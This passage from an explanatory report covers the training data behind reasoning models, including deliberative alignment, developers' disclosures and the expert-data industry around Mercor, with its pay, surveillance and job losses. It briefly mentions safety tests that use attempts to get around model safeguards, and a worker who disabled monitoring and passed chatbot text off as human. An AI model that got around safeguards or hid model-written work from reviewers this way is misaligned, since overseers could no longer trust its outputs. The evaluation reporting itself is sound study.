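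This method resembles Constitutional AI, in which people write principles and a model applies them, but it also teaches the model to recall the policy and reason from it. It resembles DAIL too, because the model that writes the examples has information that the trained model must do without. Step 3 trains the model to reproduce reasoning that follows a policy, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier statement about leaving the reasoning free.

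In OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts, including attempts to get around safeguards, o1-preview, an early version of o1, gave safe answers 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. The models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. It also doesn't include a version of o1 trained on safety reasoning written by experts. Like training with rubrics, deliberative alignment depends on a model judging the answers well, and a gap in the safety policy could affect both the examples and the rewards.

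### What later reports disclose

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that an earlier reasoning model wrote the traces for the cold start, and that annotators assessed the answers to problems this model consistently failed to solve. Reinforcement learning on reasoning then used only 3,995 problems.

Closed developers disclose less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) lists data from labelling services and paid contractors among its sources, as well as data Anthropic generated itself. It mentions workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) refers to information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". Neither card gives quantities for any of these sources.

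| Model | Material from people | Material from models | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Safety policies; other material not specified | Its own reasoning during training; safety reasoning and answers | Not specified |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Edits to cold-start traces; some other examples | About 600,000 reasoning examples; 66,000 preference judgements | Cold-start traces and some other answers |
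| Qwen3 | Amount not specified | Cold-start traces | Answers to the hardest cold-start problems |
| Claude Opus 4 | Contractors' data, including preferences; no quantities | Data generated by Anthropic; no quantities | Safety evaluation |
| GPT-5 | Data from users, trainers and researchers; no quantities | Not specified | Not specified |

The table covers models from 2024 and 2025, and developers may have trained the leading models of 2026 quite differently. In these disclosures, no developer reports how much reasoning experts wrote from scratch. A phrase such as "paid contractors" could refer to a few thousand preference labels or a million traces written by mathematicians.

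## What data companies and their workers report

AI developers don't disclose how much expert reasoning they buy. The data companies that recruit the experts release some financial figures, and journalists have obtained others. Workers have described their tasks, but usually anonymously because their contracts forbid them to discuss the details.

### The work

The fullest account is a 2026 feature in The Verge, for which Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers. Many of them worked for Mercor, a San Francisco company that started in 2023 by matching engineers with employers and now supplies experts to OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. On one Mercor project, hundreds of people wrote requests that a chatbot user might make, then wrote the ideal answer to each and a rubric for grading other answers. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

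The evidence for each kind of work varies:

| Work | What people produce | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics | Criteria for a good answer | Workers' accounts, press reports, data companies' research |
| Ideal answers | The response a model should give | Workers' accounts, developers' reports |
| Checking output | Ratings and corrections | Workers' accounts, developers' reports, job listings |
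| Simulated tasks | Files and software for a model to work with | Workers' accounts, company statements, job listings |
| Reasoning traces | The steps that led to an ideal answer | Workers' accounts, with no figures |

Rubric writing is the best documented of the newer kinds of work. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares it to designing the bar exam. Developers use rubrics to train and test models.

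Mercor calls one way of building simulated tasks "world-building". A team of lawyers, bankers or consultants pretends to work for a company, such as a mining firm considering a move into data centres, and writes a hundred or more documents for it. A second team uses these documents to set tasks that a model fails, then writes ideal answers and rubrics for them. Some simulations also need working software. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that this is why Mercor bought Deeptune, which had recreated hundreds of business applications for models to practise in.

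Some of Dzieza's interviewees wrote reasoning traces. They had to explain every step they had taken to reach an ideal answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. These traces are partly reconstructions, like the competition solvers' accounts in the experiment by Du and colleagues, and writing in a chatbot's voice makes them even less faithful to how the workers thought.

### How much of the work is writing traces

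No public figures divide experts' hours or developers' spending by kind of work, so nobody outside the industry can confirm that traces make up a large share. The indirect evidence points more towards rubrics, tests and simulated tasks. In the statement about Mercor's plans, Foody repeatedly mentions evaluations and practice environments but never written reasoning. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* sorted 4,968 open roles into twelve kinds of work, which included simulated environments and evaluation but not reasoning traces. The roles listed under mathematics, coding or professional expertise could still include trace writing.

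Claims about "reasoning data" are easy to misread as evidence that experts are writing reasoning traces. Palazzolo, in *A Competitor of Scale AI Doubles Its Revenue, Thanks to Reasoning*, links a data company's growth to reasoning models, but developers can train such models on problems with checkable answers and no traces. Business Report's *How today's AI trainers could be tomorrow's displaced workers* describes experts breaking their jobs down into step-by-step tasks, which could mean traces, rubrics or simulations. In The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering*, the tasks are supposed to mirror human thought processes, but the examples are writing code, validating theories and analysing simulations.

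Developers also have an economic reason to want more rubrics than traces, because they can reuse a rubric for every attempt at a task, while a trace is only one example.

### The market for expert data

Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. About 91% of it, or $559 million, came from companies that develop AI models.

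Gross revenue is the total that customers pay, and most of it goes to the experts. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, puts the contractors' share at about two thirds. That would be roughly $410 million in six months, or $2.3 million a day. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that by August Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. The increase is plausible because the company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June.

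In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. The new valuation was ten times the company's annualized gross revenue in June and about thirty times the share of that revenue it kept after paying contractors.

Figures for its main competitors are less certain:

| Company | Reported revenue | Difficulty in comparing it |
|---|---|---|
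| Mercor | $614 million, first half of 2026 | Includes money passed on to contractors |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion, 2025 | Comes from a press report that gives no accounting basis |
| Scale AI | Annual rate of $1 billion, reached in 2025 | Includes software as well as data |

The Surge figure comes from *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026). It is consistent with an earlier Reuters report, cited by SiliconANGLE (2025), that Surge had annual revenue above $1 billion and had never raised outside money. The Scale figure comes from an interview with the company's chief executive, *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026). *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) repeats TIME's estimate that each leading developer spends about $1 billion a year on human data.

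Depending on so few customers is risky. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed by July. Scale lost customers after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025 and hired its founder. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that some of Mercor's growth that year came from customers that had left Scale.

### What Mercor's spending on models shows

Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employee salaries. This comparison appears to leave out the pay of the experts who make the data, because they are contractors.

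If Mercor had paid its employees $20 million in the first half of 2026, a figure invented for illustration, inference would have cost $60 million, about a seventh of the roughly $410 million paid to contractors. The ratio of inference spending to employee salaries could therefore be high while people still did most of the paid work on the data. A company with few employees can also reach a high ratio without having replaced anyone.

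Foody doesn't say which tasks the models do. Some of the cost may come from recruitment, because Mercor uses AI to interview applicants, and some may come from testing whether a model fails a new task. Foody claims that the spending makes Mercor's staff better at their jobs. He also extends the ratio to the whole economy and suggests that annual growth could approach 10%, but this is speculation.

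The contractors' share of revenue would be a better sign of automation, because Mercor should be able to pay them a smaller share if models took over their work. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. But lower pay or higher prices would also raise the margin, and Mercor has cut pay on at least one large project. The company forecasts a margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, but the published figures do not show how much would come from automation.

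### From general annotators to specialists

In September 2025, xAI laid off about 500 people, roughly a third of its annotation team. Business Insider reported that the cuts fell mainly on general annotators, and xAI announced that it would increase its number of specialist annotators tenfold.

Specialist qualifications don't guarantee steady work. The same month, Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, had dismissed more than 200 people who rated and improved the output of Google's AI products. Many had master's degrees or doctorates. According to internal documents that Wired saw, the company was using raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. Some workers linked the dismissals to their complaints about pay and conditions, so automation may not have been the only cause.

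Scale's cuts are weaker evidence of automation. In July 2025, it laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. In a memo described by OODA Loop, its chief executive blamed hiring too many people too quickly, as well as shifts in demand. Its finance chief later told CNBC that the data business had grown every month since the Meta deal, according to Newsio (2025). But Scale expects other products to become its main source of revenue, and Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) describes a move towards AI applications and government work.

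Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that data companies now recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. Some of Mercor's contractors used to work for Goldman Sachs or McKinsey. Developers want these professionals partly for knowledge that businesses won't sell. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* explains that developers hire former employees who understand a company's procedures and are willing to help automate them. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* notes that Foody has acknowledged that this could compromise trade secrets.

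Journalists often take this work because they have lost other work. Several journalists Nieman Lab interviewed used Outlier, Scale's platform for freelance annotators, to supplement or replace their income from journalism. In Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a reporter who worked for Meta compares AI to a car and people to its fuel. Data companies may also want material that journalists made for other purposes, and Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* describes one example. Notes made during an investigation could record a reporter's thinking better than an explanation written afterwards, but they may contain confidential information.

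### Pay

AITraining.jobs found a median advertised rate of $50 an hour across 3,262 listings, with typical rates between $35 and $150. Rates for similar expertise differ greatly between companies. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives each platform's median for December 2026:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
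| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

Some of these differences arise because the platforms recruit in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the medians for law, medicine and finance together ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. A few contractors reportedly earn $1,000 an hour. The hiring company Deel reports that data annotators in the Philippines earn $15 an hour.

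Advertised rates don't show how much people earn, because paid work may be irregular. Someone who works 20 hours at $50 an hour and spends another 8 unpaid hours waiting for tasks earns about $36 an hour overall.

Waiting for tasks is common among ordinary data workers. In 2025, the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the campaign group TechEquity published a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. The median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. A quarter relied on public assistance. People who answer a union's survey may be less satisfied than most, and the sample is too small to represent every kind of data work. The survey is still useful because the job listings don't show how long workers wait.

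Pay can also fall during a project. Dzieza describes about 5,000 Mercor workers who tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Mercor ended the project early and invited them to a new one with the same task at $16 an hour, below the minimum wage in California and some other states. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed described a similar pattern: the work became more demanding over time while pay fell and time limits got shorter.

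### Cancelled projects and monitoring

Projects stop and start partly because of how developers use the data. A developer that finds its model weak in chemistry may order a batch of tasks from chemists, then pause the project while it trains the model on them, which leaves the contractors without work. It may want no more tasks if the results are good, or ask for a different kind or switch to another supplier if they are disappointing.

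One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, joined a project that stopped after two days and was cancelled within a week. A later project also required that the model fail each task, but allowed no extra time and paid $8 an hour less. Mercor told Dzieza that contract work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something more like a full-time job.

Mercor also requires many contractors to install software that records what they do on their computers. It can classify time as unproductive, which may reduce their pay, and it prompts them to confirm that they are working if they stop typing for a few minutes. Data companies use such software to check hours and to catch people who have a chatbot do the work. It is poorly suited to difficult reasoning tasks, because a person who is thinking about a problem may not type for some time.

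The monitoring has led to legal disputes. Moneywise reports complaints of intrusive surveillance and open cases over whether Mercor controls its contractors as closely as an employer would. If courts decide that it does, Mercor could owe them overtime and other benefits, and expert data would cost more.

### Workers' accounts of quality

Pressure to work faster can lead specialists who are paid for their judgement to submit partly model-written text. A retail specialist told Dzieza that the time allowed for a task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. The specialist switched off the monitoring software, asked chatbots for a question that a model couldn't answer, and then had another chatbot make it sound human.

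Other workers avoided this but put in unpaid hours. A television producer read instructions with the timer off and finished difficult tasks without pay to stay within the time limit. If many workers leave hours unrecorded, a data company will underestimate how long good work takes and may set the next limit too low.

Lawyers, scientists and designers also complained that inexperienced managers gave them contradictory instructions. When asked for guidance, one manager reportedly sent a picture of a dog and advised them to use their judgement. The labelling experiments showed that vague instructions can account for much of the disagreement between annotators. Experts who each guess what a customer wants may write conflicting rubrics even if they agree about the subject.

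These accounts come from people willing to speak to a journalist, and they don't show how common bad data is. Developers can test a batch by training a model on it, so they may reject much of the poor work. But workers rarely learn why a project ended, and neither developers nor data companies publish rejection rates.

### Replacement or growing demand

Contractors often say that they are training their replacements. One quoted in Tangermann's *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* joked about this with friends. Mercor's business depends on teaching models to do professional work, and Fortune (2026) describes it as a challenge to executives who say that human judgement is beyond AI.

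The best evidence that experts can eliminate their own jobs by training models concerns the training jobs themselves. A linguist told Dzieza that they had submitted three or four rubrics a week for about a year, each for a question the model got wrong. By late 2025, the model could find the right papers on even obscure theories and languages, and the linguist struggled to complete even one rubric a week. Five months after the project ended, the linguist had found no other work. The model may have improved for reasons unrelated to the linguist's rubrics.

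There is less evidence that experts have lost their original jobs because of the data. The television producer and Katya both lost work to ChatGPT before they began training models, so their own contributions can't have caused those losses. Others took up the work because the job market was weak. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer began looking for other income after a producer failed to pay a six-figure fee, and found Mercor through a post offering writers $150 an hour. No study follows a profession from the time its members sell their expertise to a later fall in employment.

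Overall demand for experts has grown quickly. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* reports that hiring of AI trainers grew by 283% in 2025, and that more than 70,000 people now do this work for over 600 organisations. The growth figure covers international hiring through Deel, not the whole labour market. Mercor's payments to contractors are better evidence of money spent. They rose from more than $1.5 million a day in late 2025 to more than $4 million a day in August 2026.

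Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge increases as models become more capable, because every occupation has its own procedures and standards. Foody says Mercor's network includes more than five million experts, but the 30,000 contractors it pays each day are about 0.6% of that number. A contractor quoted in Slashdot's *Meet the Journalists Training AI Models for Meta and OpenAI* also concluded from the work that models would need people for a very long time. Nieman Lab published that interview with the contractor, a journalist, in February 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

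Both views can be right, because developers can need more experts overall but fewer in a particular subject. When the linguist's project ended, the available jobs were for doctors, teachers and human-resources managers. A data company can switch its recruiting from linguistics to medicine in a week, which is faster than a linguist can retrain as a doctor.

Mercor expects its mix of customers to change, with AI developers providing less than a third of its revenue by 2030 and most of the rest coming from start-ups and large companies that want to test or adapt models for their own work. It also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.
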